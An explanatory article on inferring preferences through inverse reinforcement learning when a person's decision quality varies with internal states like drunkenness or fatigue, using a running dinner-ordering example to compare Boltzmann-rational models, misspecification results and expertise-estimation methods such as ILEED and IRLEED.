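# Inferring preferences from agents whose decision quality varies with their state

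## What does it mean for decision quality to vary with an agent's state?

Preference inference means trying to work out what someone wants from what they do. Economists use shopping records, psychologists use laboratory choices, and machine-learning researchers use logs of people driving, clicking or guiding a robot. All of them must assume something about how well people choose. People's choices change when they are drunk, tired, hungry, stressed or distracted, but a common assumption is that a given person chooses about equally well all the time.

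Nadia orders dinner from either a noodle shop or a kebab shop. She chooses noodles in 88 of 100 orders when sober and 55 of 100 when drunk. An observer who sees only the orders wants to know which food she prefers, and by how much. The sober orders point clearly to noodles, but the drunk ones are harder to interpret. When drunk, Nadia may have the same preference but choose less reliably, she may want something different, or she may wrongly believe the noodle shop has closed. Pooling all 200 orders gives noodles a share of 71.5%, which doesn't describe her choices in either state.

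### Preferences, reward functions and decision models

An observer can say that drink made Nadia choose badly only if her preferences can differ from her choices, and not every discipline defines preference in a way that allows this. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) sets out the main usages. Economists often treat preference as choice, so that whoever picks A over B prefers A. Philosophers and some social scientists ask people what they prefer, though people may answer dishonestly and the wording of a question can sway them. Psychologists look at both decisions and judgements of liking and disliking. On the strict economic usage, Nadia cannot make a mistake, because whatever she orders is what she prefers. To call decisions better or worse, we have to treat preference as a comparative attitude, wanting one thing more than another, which a choice may express well or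 badly.

A reward function represents an agent's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of IRL, in which the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment. The definition does not include information about the agent's own condition, such as whether it has slept.

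Steinhardt and Evans stress in a post on the pitfalls of IRL that nobody observes a reward function directly. The observer therefore needs a decision model, an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Any decision model simple enough to use will be wrong somewhere, which is called misspecification. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An inaccurate reward function is acceptable to an engineer who wants a robot to copy a driver, provided the copying works, but not to someone who wants to know what the driver cares about.

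### The Boltzmann rule

The simplest decision model has the agent always pick the best option. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts there: it poses the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Applied to Nadia, that model breaks at once, because a single sober kebab order is incompatible with any preference for noodles. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how the field quickly moved to an agent who makes mistakes, with options becoming exponentially more probable as their value rises. An agent of this sort is Boltzmann-rational. It chooses option a with probability

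P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)),

where V(a) is the value of option a and the sum runs over all the options b. In a problem with many steps, V(a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices follow value.

With only two options, we can simplify the fraction by dividing its top and bottom by the numerator. If the better option is worth d more than the other, the agent picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). Suppose Nadia values noodles one unit above kebabs, so d = 1. When she is sober (β = 2), she orders noodles with probability 0.88, and when she is drunk (β = 0.2), with probability 0.55. At β = 0 she would order either with probability 0.5, and as β grows the probability that she orders noodles approaches 1.

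Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and d, so for a given β, errors are more likely when the options are close in value. At β = 0.2, with a gap in value of 1, Nadia's choice of dinner is close to a coin toss. If one of the dishes contained something she is allergic to, and the gap were 30, she would avoid it more than 99 times in 100.

The rule also determines how much an observer should learn from each order. Suppose an observer is undecided between two hypotheses, that Nadia values noodles one unit above kebabs or the reverse. One sober noodle order favours the noodle hypothesis by 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7 to 1, while one drunk noodle order favours it by 0.55 to 0.45, or about 1.2 to 1. Her drunk orders would have to include ten more noodle dinners than kebabs to provide as much evidence as one sober noodle order. So if drink only lowers Nadia's β, her drunk choices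 are still evidence about the same preference, though very weak.

The formula has some theoretical support as well as being convenient. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work by Ortega and Braun in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and can spend a limited amount of energy, measured by β, on finding out which are good. Such an agent does best by following the Boltzmann rule. If this reading of β is right, we would expect β to fall when people are tired or drunk, because they have less energy to spend.

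Most work that uses the rule nonetheless keeps β constant. Ghosal and colleagues find that earlier papers either leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at a single value, often chosen by rule of thumb. Ramachandran and Amir make a stronger assumption, that the agent's way of acting does not change over time or in response to what it did and saw earlier. This excludes the effects of earlier events such as drinking four beers.

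### Internal state and situation

The word "state" can be confusing here because it has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning. There, s stands for the state the agent is in at each step, and a policy gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every s. Steinhardt and Evans define the set of states as those that "the agent and environment can be in", which could include drunkenness. But in their car example, the states are the car's possible locations and orientations. This is the normal practice, so s usually describes the external circumstances of a choice rather than the agent's internal state, such as being sober, tired or distracted.

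The difference matters because a model of "state-dependent rationality" may not include the agent's internal condition, such as a hangover. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that the same person can choose well in some states and badly in others. Lerner uses s to describe the environment, arguing that it is often the best available sign of where a task becomes noisy or unfamiliar, but acknowledges that other cases require modelling changes in the person's attention, knowledge and mood. This β(s) can represent a learner driver who copes with empty roads but handles roundabouts badly. If a practised driver takes the same roundabout well on Monday and badly on Tuesday after a night without sleep, β(s) can't account for the change, because s is the same on both days.

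In principle, this is easy to fix by writing s as a pair (x, z), where x is the situation and z is the agent's internal state, and letting β depend on both. Two difficulties remain. The first is that the observer often sees x but not z. A dashboard camera, for example, records the roundabout but not how badly the driver slept. The second is that people sometimes foresee their own z. Someone who expects to be drunk by midnight can leave the car keys at home, so a model that includes z has to specify whether the agent anticipates the periods when it will decide badly and plans around them.

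### Four things a state can change

An agent's internal state may lower β, which makes its choices more random, but it may also change the agent's planning, beliefs or preferences. An observer should draw a different conclusion in each case.

Distraction can cause **random errors**. Suppose a man on a work call presses the button next to the one he meant on a vending machine. His purchase is poor evidence about his taste in crisps, so the observer should keep the estimate that his other purchases support. If he pressed a button without considering the options, his choice was a lapse, meaning that it didn't depend on their values. Higher stakes make Boltzmann errors rarer, but not lapses. Both kinds of error are spread across the options, so over enough purchases he still buys his favourite snack most often.

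An agent's state can change its planning depth, the number of future steps it considers explicitly before acting. For example, a tired driver who dislikes queues and wants to get home may still join the queue in front of her, because the quicker route requires thinking three turnings ahead. The observer should conclude that her choice reflects the near consequences and gives almost no evidence about the distant ones. If the observer treats her error as noise, more data of the same kind will not help, because she errs in the same direction every time she is tired. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) criticise standard models for adding noise of a constant size to the optimal decision instead of representing the limit on computation directly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) represents this limit directly, with agents that plan a little, act on the partial plan and then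 plan again, and that make mistakes because they did not look far enough ahead.

**Beliefs.** Someone under stress misremembers a cafe's opening hours and walks there after it has closed. Steinhardt and Evans use the closed cafe to show that an observer who assumes she had full knowledge would conclude that the walk was her goal. She actually wanted a drink at the cafe and thought it was open. To infer this, the observer has to guess what she believed, and several guesses may fit. In their other example, a person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may falsely believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Beliefs can also improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose reward function and β both stay fixed while its estimate of the rewards improves, so its early choices understate how much it values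 things it has yet to learn about.

An agent's state can change what it wants, as opposed to how well it pursues it. Suppose a man who would order only coffee if he had already eaten arrives hungry, orders a large meal, and enjoys it. This is a preference shift, and an observer would be wrong to discount the order as a bad decision. The order is good evidence of what he wants when hungry, but poor evidence of what he wants when fed. One could also say that he has a single, stable preference for eating when hungry, and write one reward function with hunger as an input. The two descriptions are equivalent for predicting his lunch, but they differ when he does a week's shopping on an empty stomach, because he is then choosing food for times when he will be fed.

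The boundaries are not always sharp. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* describes a person who stacks lettered blocks to spell "fiery" with the spelling "firey" in mind. For a while, this person competently pursues the wrong goal. An observer who watches only the blocks might infer a new preference, though the person wanted to spell the word correctly throughout.

We cannot work out from choice rates alone why Nadia's late orders differ from her sober ones. She would order noodles 55% of the time if drink lowered β from 2 to 0.2 while the gap in value, d, stayed at 1, but also if it lowered d to 0.1 while β stayed at 2. In the first case she keeps her preference but chooses ten times less precisely, while in the second she chooses as precisely as ever but has almost stopped caring which dinner she gets. She could also order noodles at the same rate because she believes the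 noodle shop has probably closed, or because she fails to think about how a kebab will sit the next morning. Alcohol could plausibly cause all of these changes in one evening, and it would take experiments to find out how far it does.

### From random noise to structured error

IRL researchers adopted the Boltzmann rule to tolerate mistakes, and for some years they usually assumed that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that human errors are systematic. People hold false beliefs for long periods, plan poorly, and abandon their plans when temptation is near. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only for random error can predict the daily smoking very well, but an observer who relies on it will conclude that the person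 values smoking. In a similar case from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. By the sixth day of waiting, an observer who assumes optimal choice plus noise is very confident that she does not care about the task.

Evans and colleagues proposed building the biases into the decision model and inferring them together with the preferences. Their agents, however, have the same bias and noise level in every decision, whereas Nadia's impairment comes and goes. That makes her harder to model, because the observer has to know or guess which condition she was in when she placed each order. But the observer also sees her choose between the same two dinners when she is unimpaired, and the smoker's record has no such unimpaired choices.

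## What goes wrong when a model treats decision quality as constant?

The simplest way to handle an agent like Nadia is to ignore her changes of state and use one β for all her choices. To see how this misleads, suppose an observer knows that d, the gap in value between noodles and kebabs, is either +1 or −1, and wants to find out which. Under the Boltzmann rule, one kebab order multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by

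[1/(1 + exp(−β))] / [1/(1 + exp(β))] = exp(β).

This factor is about 148 at β = 5 but only about 1.22 at β = 0.2, Nadia's true value when she is drunk. An observer who assumes β = 5 will therefore treat a single kebab order she makes while drunk as almost conclusive evidence that she prefers kebabs.

A few more orders may not correct the mistake. Each noodle order cancels one kebab order, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. In five drunk orders, Nadia picks kebabs at least three times with probability 0.41. When she does, an observer who assumes β = 5 wrongly favours a preference for kebabs by at least 148 to 1, although the correct odds after five drunk orders never exceed 2.7 to 1.

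Underestimating β does less damage here. If she orders noodles five times in a row while sober (β = 2), the odds that she prefers noodles are about 22,000 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 puts the odds at only 2.7 to 1, which is far too cautious but still correctly favors noodles.

### Reversed priorities

A wrong β can distort the observer's confidence about a single pair of options. A different problem arises when β varies between choices that the observer must later weigh against each other.

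Suppose Nadia chooses her dinner sober and her journey home drunk. Noodles are worth 1 more to her than a kebab, and a taxi is worth 3 more than the night bus. An observer assumes β = 1 for both choices and has seen enough of them to know exactly how often she picks each option. The observer estimates each difference in value by dividing the log odds of her choices by the assumed β.

| Choice | True gap | True β | How often she picks the better option | Gap inferred at β = 1 |
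|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles over kebab | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Taxi over night bus | 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.6 |

Now suppose Nadia can only afford either noodles and the bus or a kebab and the taxi, and that the values of the food and the ride add. The inferred gaps favour noodles and the bus by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, but Nadia actually prefers the kebab and the taxi by 3 − 1 = 2.

More data can't fix this, because the observer already knows the percentages exactly. Choosing a different constant doesn't help either. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, both inferred gaps double, and dinner still looks more than three times as important as the journey home. The observer gets the order of two gaps wrong whenever Nadia's β is higher for the less important choice and the ratio of the two βs exceeds the ratio of the two gaps. Here those ratios are 10 and 3.

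Skalse and Abate prove a general result that explains why the reversal happens. If an observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β, the inferred reward function will rank every possible policy correctly only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational with some constant β. That constant can differ from the assumed one, because a wrong constant only rescales the rewards. The guarantee does not cover a β that changes from one choice to another.

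They also prove a weaker guarantee, whose conditions Nadia does meet. If an agent takes every action at least occasionally, and takes the best action most often in each situation, the observer will still identify the best policy for that environment. Nadia usually picks noodles and usually picks the taxi, so the observer correctly infers that having both would be best. The mistake matters only when she can't have both, which is when an assistant would most need to know her priorities.

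### Is it safer to guess low?

Most of the experimental evidence on wrong decision models dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from simulated people, whose true reward functions the researchers know. Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and each colour had its own reward. Their simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing when to stop a robot. The observer inferred the rewards from five pieces of feedback.

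The study compared three ways of setting β. One observer assumed β = 1, a second knew the true value, and a third estimated it beforehand from feedback on four reward functions it already knew. The study scored each by regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred rewards works as well as acting on the true ones, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random.

When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, assuming β = 1 led to high regret, while using the estimated β did about as well as using the true one. When the people were more reliable than β = 1, the same assumption did little harm, though it made the inferred rewards less accurate. A low guess for β therefore suits an observer who only needs to act well better than one who wants to know how much a person values each colour.

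If someone picks an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most exp(−βg). The higher the assumed β, the more a single mistake counts against that reward function. Assuming a low β can also cause errors, even when the chooser is perfect. A perfect chooser who values noodles 1 above kebabs always orders noodles, but for any finite β above zero, a gap of 2 fits those orders better than a gap of 1. The observer gets the direction of the preference right but can get its size wrong. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a low β is safe with a perfect chooser, because the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. This claim is too strong because their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.

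Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with a newer algorithm. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. They simulated gridworld experts at four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tried each value as the assumed β for each expert. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the algorithm did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. In their main experiments, though, they gave the algorithm the true β, which is unknown when the demonstrator is a real person.

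Ghosal and colleagues ran a small study with seven people. They told each participant the reward function, so the right answer was known. They made demonstrating a route hard by moving the grid at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the participant didn't press a key. Comparing two routes was easy and had no time limit. Estimating β instead of assuming 1 improved inference from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and the analysis appears to treat them as independent. The study still illustrates how the same person can be reliable in one task and unreliable in another a few minutes later.

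A wrong β can also lead the observer to request the wrong kind of feedback. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were very noisy. A noisy demonstrator can take many routes, most of which reveal little about the rewards, whereas for a comparison the observer can choose two routes whose differences are informative. An observer who overrates demonstrations will keep requesting them. In the user study, the benefit of estimating β was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

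Some recent work lets the rationality parameter β vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard IRL treats all demonstrations as equally informative. Its method assumes one reward function but allows a different β for each of two sets of demonstrations, because people attend to different features of the task in each set. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between individual comparisons used to train language models.

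### When the errors are systematic

Lowering β makes the observer more cautious, but it doesn't show which way a person tends to err. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who make systematic errors and studied what happens when the observer assumes the errors are random. They created these people by changing one part at a time of the standard calculation for finding an optimal plan. In that calculation, the value of a situation is the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. Discounting the future more heavily, for example, produces a short-sighted person, and exaggerating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist.

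They found that modelling these people as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than making no inference at all. One set of environments had 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who considers them equally likely gives the true one a probability of 1/64, and a confident inference from the wrong model can push that probability much lower.

In one example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead doesn't notice the larger reward and walks to the small one. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take that route only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that the person cares little about the larger reward, and every repeat of the walk strengthens that conclusion.

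In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameters still did much better than one who used the Boltzmann model. Assuming a similar type also helped. When the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, an observer who assumed steep discounting did better than one who assumed random error. Likewise, when the person discounted steeply, assuming a fixed planning limit worked better than assuming random error.

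Ghosal and colleagues viewed the Boltzmann model more favourably. They simulated people who were short-sighted and also tended to judge an experience by its most intense moment. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 with the correct model of both biases. The last two figures have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, so the difference between them could be noise. For optimists, however, estimating β was no better than assuming β = 1.

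The two sets of results are probably compatible. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for their Boltzmann observer and scored it by the probability it assigned to the true reward function, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A lower β would have made the observer less confident and probably improved its score. Ghosal and colleagues found this pattern with short-sighted demonstrators: inference got worse when they raised the assumed β from 1 to 5 and better when they lowered it to 0.5. A well-chosen β can therefore limit the damage from a systematic error, even though the model still misrepresents the error's cause.

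### Can a small modelling error cause a large mistake?

Any usable decision model is wrong somewhere, and even a nearly correct one can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for problems where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

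The construction places a bias exactly where the observer happens to look. In the example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 generally prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues an interval around one high number. The interval is so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. If the only action in the data falls inside it, the observer concludes that the person prefers high numbers.

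Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the observed actions precisely. Drink and tiredness don't produce a bias matched in this way, but drunk or tired choices can still be overrepresented in the data. For example, every record of how Nadia travels home might come from a night when she was drunk.

The same paper proves a more reassuring result for cases where both the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the real and assumed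 choice probabilities. The number c describes how sharply the choices distinguish between nearby reward functions.

Hong and colleagues give a simple example that violates this requirement. In a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too loose to help with impaired choices. For Nadia's dinner, with d between −1 and 1, c is about 0.42 at β = 2 but only about 0.01 at β = 0.2. If the observer assumes β = 2 for her drunk orders, the theorem limits the squared error to roughly 70. The squared error can't exceed 4 when both the true and inferred d are in that range, so the bound rules out no possible error. With unlimited data, the observer would infer a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.81.

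Hong and colleagues also simulated several biases in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They found that small errors in modelling the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate all ten together. Estimates of the landing pad's location steadily improved as the assumed model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated policy.

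This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better inferences, but weaker evidence about temporary impairment, because combining ten players into one policy averages out the differences between a player's good and bad spells. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the paper as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle", although Hong and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion.

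### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that imperfect choice can help the observer, provided that the observer models it correctly. A perfect chooser always picks the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, so the observer can't learn the size of the gap from the choices. If the chooser is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who knows β and has enough data can work out the gap exactly from the rate of mistakes.

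Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into another lane, with four possible values for how much a driver cares about keeping up speed. An observer who knew how many steps ahead each driver planned tried to infer this value from the driver's behavior. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the observer learned almost nothing about the value. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the value with certainty.

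Nadia's journey home illustrates this for temporary impairment. When sober, she would take the taxi 99.8% of the time if it were worth 3 more than the bus, and 99.97% of the time if it were worth 4 more. An observer would need to see very many sober journeys to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. When drunk, she would take the taxi 65% or 69% of the time, respectively. If the true gap is 3, each drunk choice provides on average about 60% more evidence against a gap of 4 than a sober choice does. Her sober choices are still much better evidence that she prefers the taxi at all.

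The observer must know that β is 0.2 to use the drunk choices this way, because different combinations of β and the gap can produce the same choice rates.

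## How can a model let random error depend on the state?

Letting decision quality vary is straightforward for a single choice. The observer uses β = 2 for Nadia's sober dinner orders and β = 0.2 for her drunk ones. Her journey home involves many choices, and she may make some more reliably than others. The observer can apply β(s) to each choice along the way or build it into the route's total reward. The two methods can give different predictions of her most likely route.

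### Applying β(s) to each choice

Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The step-by-step model is

P(a | s) = exp(β(s)·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β(s)·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over the available actions b, and s includes Nadia's internal state as well as her surroundings.

We can derive this formula by supposing that precise choice takes effort. In situation s, the agent sets the probabilities p(a) of its actions to maximise

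Σ p(a)·Q(s, a) + H(p)/β(s).

The first term is the expected value of the choice. H(p) = −Σ p(a)·log p(a) is its entropy, which is larger when the choice is more random, and 1/β(s) is how much value the agent will give up for one more unit of entropy. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative Q(s, a) − (log p(a) + 1)/β(s) has to be the same for every action at the maximum. So log p(a) equals β(s)·Q(s, a) plus a constant, which gives the formula above. The argument still holds if the trade-off between value and entropy differs from state to state, so β can vary.

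For any two actions a and b, the formula implies

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β(s)·[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If β(s) is positive, the better action is always more likely, and lowering β(s) towards zero only brings the probabilities closer together. The model can therefore describe carelessness, but not a driver who usually takes the wrong turning when tired. A negative β(s) would make the worst action the most likely, which is rarely realistic.

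The guarantee depends on Q being correct. An agent that is still learning its rewards, like the one in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, can estimate Q badly and so favour the wrong action at any β.

Q also depends on whether the agent foresees its own mistakes. Suppose Nadia buys a ticket home while sober (β = 2), before she goes out. The bus is worth 9 to her. The train is worth 10 if she changes to the right platform and 0 if she picks the wrong one. She will be drunk (β = 0.2) when she picks the platform, so she will get it right with probability 0.88. If she ignores the risk, she values the train at 10 and buys a train ticket 88% of the time. If she foresees it, she values the train at 8.8 and buys a train ticket only 41% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes that she ignores the risk will underestimate how much she likes the train.

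### Putting β(s) inside the cost of a route

Lerner starts from a model that applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes. If c(s) is the cost of passing through situation s, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−β·Σ c(s)), where the sum covers every step of the route. With a constant β, it makes no difference whether we multiply the total cost or the cost of each step. Lerner replaces β with β(s) inside the sum, so that the probability of a route is proportional to

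exp(−Σ β(s)·c(s)).

This can lead the model to predict that a person will usually choose the worse option. Suppose Nadia can walk home by a short route with two steps or a long one with three, and each step costs her 1. She chooses well on the short route (β = 1) but badly on the long one (β = 0.3), which is dark and unfamiliar. Weighted by β, the cost is 2 for the short route and 0.9 for the long one. The model therefore predicts that she takes the long route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or 75%, although it costs her more.

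No constant positive β gives this result. She would take the long route 27% of the time at β = 1 and 43% of the time at β = 0.3. The step-by-step model also keeps that probability below 50%, because it uses one β for the choice at the fork. Lerner meant the change to represent poor choices on the dark path, but in this example it makes Nadia seek the path out.

This is because β(s) and c(s) appear only as a product. The formula predicts the same behaviour for Nadia as for someone with β = 1 everywhere who thinks each step on the long route costs 0.3. It could describe a person who stops noticing unpleasant things in the dark, but that would be a change in how much costs affect her choice of route, not random error.

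To fit the model, Lerner describes each situation with a list of numerical features φ(s), such as how dark or busy a street is. One set of weights, θ_R, turns the features into a cost, and another, θ_β, turns them into a rationality parameter. For person i and route ξ, the log-likelihood is

log P(ξ | θ_R, θ_βⁱ) = −Σ (θ_βⁱ·φ(s))(θ_R·φ(s)) − log Z,

where the sum runs over the situations on the route, and Z adds up the exponentiated weighted costs, exp(−Σ β(s)·c(s)), of all possible routes so that the probabilities sum to 1. The observer adds the log-likelihoods of everyone's routes to the log prior probabilities of the weights, then looks for the weights that give the highest total. Everyone shares θ_R, but each person has their own θ_β.

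People need to share θ_R because, with only one person, swapping θ_R and θ_β leaves the probability of every route unchanged, so an observer can't tell from the data which set of weights describes what she wants. Lerner acknowledges that the two sets are redundant in this case. An observer could instead treat sober Nadia and drunk Nadia as two people with the same θ_R, provided that drink doesn't change her preferences. Even then, the overall scale of the rewards is undetermined, because doubling θ_R and halving every θ_β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

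The likelihood also allows β(s) to be negative, since nothing restricts the sign of θ_β·φ(s). Where β(s) is negative, the model makes worse steps more likely than better ones. Setting β(s) = exp(θ_β·φ(s)) would keep β(s) positive but would not remove the side effect in the walking example.

Lerner tested the model only in a small gridworld, using simulated agents that followed it exactly. The method recovered the true weights, which were (0, 1) for reward and (1, 100) for rationality. This shows that the fitting procedure can work when the model is true, but not that people behave as the model assumes. Lerner also planned to test whether β(s) predicted people's actions better than a constant β, using existing recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but never ran those experiments.

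### One β for each comparison

An observer can apply a varying β to whole routes without the side effect by using the same β for both routes in a comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, do this for teachers who watch two clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. If r(σ) is the total reward in clip σ, the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

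1/(1 + exp(−β(σ₁, σ₂)·[r(σ₁) − r(σ₂)])).

Here β depends on the pair of clips, but it multiplies both totals equally, so the better clip is still the more likely choice. Each teacher has a speciality, where β is highest, and is less reliable the further the clips are from it.

Their experiments used four simulated teachers and two standard control tasks. In one task, a simulated figure had to learn to walk. Its average final reward was 890 when the learning algorithm sent each comparison to the teacher with the highest β, and 259 when the algorithm picked teachers at random. In the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 756 and 396. Each method had only five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied so much that the difference in that task could be due to chance.

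The algorithm also received the teachers' true β values when choosing among them, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would be impossible with real people. The experiment therefore shows how much an algorithm can gain from knowing which teachers are reliable at what, but not how it could find this out.

### Estimating who is good at what

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to estimate reliability from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy to copy and does not infer a reward function. It gives each demonstrator i a list of skill levels ω_i and each situation a list f(s) of how much each skill matters there. The demonstrator's expertise in that situation is

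ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s)·ω_i),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If there are n possible actions and π* is the expert policy, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

P_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s)·π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/n.

The demonstrator follows the expert policy with probability ρ_i(s) and otherwise picks an action at random, so 1 − ρ_i(s) is a lapse rate that varies with the state. For continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, lower expertise instead spreads the demonstrator's movements more widely around the expert's. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, also mix policies with weights that depend on the state, but their policies differ in planning depth.

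ILEED estimates the expert policy and each demonstrator's expertise together, from data that records who gave each demonstration but not how skilled they are. In a worked example with three actions, one demonstrator takes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time in a particular state, while another takes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Someone who followed the first pattern one time in seven and otherwise picked at random would produce the second. Copying both demonstrators would lead to the best action 60% of the time, whereas ILEED recovers the first demonstrator's 80%.

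These choices alone don't prove that the better demonstrator is an expert. The true expert might always take the first action, and the better demonstrator might lapse 30% of the time, which would also produce 80%, 10% and 10%. ILEED needs other situations that draw on the same skills to rule this out. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it can recover the expert policy if the situations overlap in the right way and the observer already knows which skills each situation requires, though in practice ILEED has to learn those skill requirements too.

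Only one of the four ILEED experiments let expertise vary by situation. In the other three, which included both human datasets, the researchers found that this added nothing over a single expertise level per demonstrator. In one human dataset, six people controlled a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, against 61.6% for the strongest competing method, though the two tied at 78% when trained on everyone's data. In the other, which contained chess endgames, ILEED's estimates of expertise rose with the players' ratings across all five rating groups, from 0.921 to 0.933.

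In the experiment where expertise did depend on the situation, three simulated demonstrators faced three tasks in a row: opening a locked door, getting past lava and crossing an empty room. Each demonstrator was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED got an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for a version of ILEED with one expertise level per demonstrator. When all the demonstrators were experts at everything, both versions scored 0.89.

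Letting modeled expertise vary with the situation can therefore help a lot when people's skills differ sharply between parts of a task. But the evidence for this comes from demonstrators that the researchers designed to differ in this way. There is no sign of a benefit in the two human datasets, and neither was collected to study temporary impairment.

### Separating imprecision from mistaken values

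Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend this work to infer a reward function. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all demonstrators share a true reward r(s, a), but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version, r(s, a) + ε_i(s, a). The probability of an action is

P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i·Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i is the action's long-run value under the distorted reward. Despite the similar name, IRLEED doesn't let precision vary by situation: β_i is a single number for each demonstrator. Only the distortion ε_i can differ between situations.

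The distortion lets the model represent systematic errors, which a positive β(s) cannot. If a demonstrator overvalues one corner of a grid, they can be very precise and still usually go the wrong way. But a distorted reward looks the same as an unusual preference. IRLEED treats the difference as an error because it assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The data could even fit a shared reward of zero, with a different ε_i for each person. Beliaev and Pedarsani point this out and penalize large distortions to discourage it.

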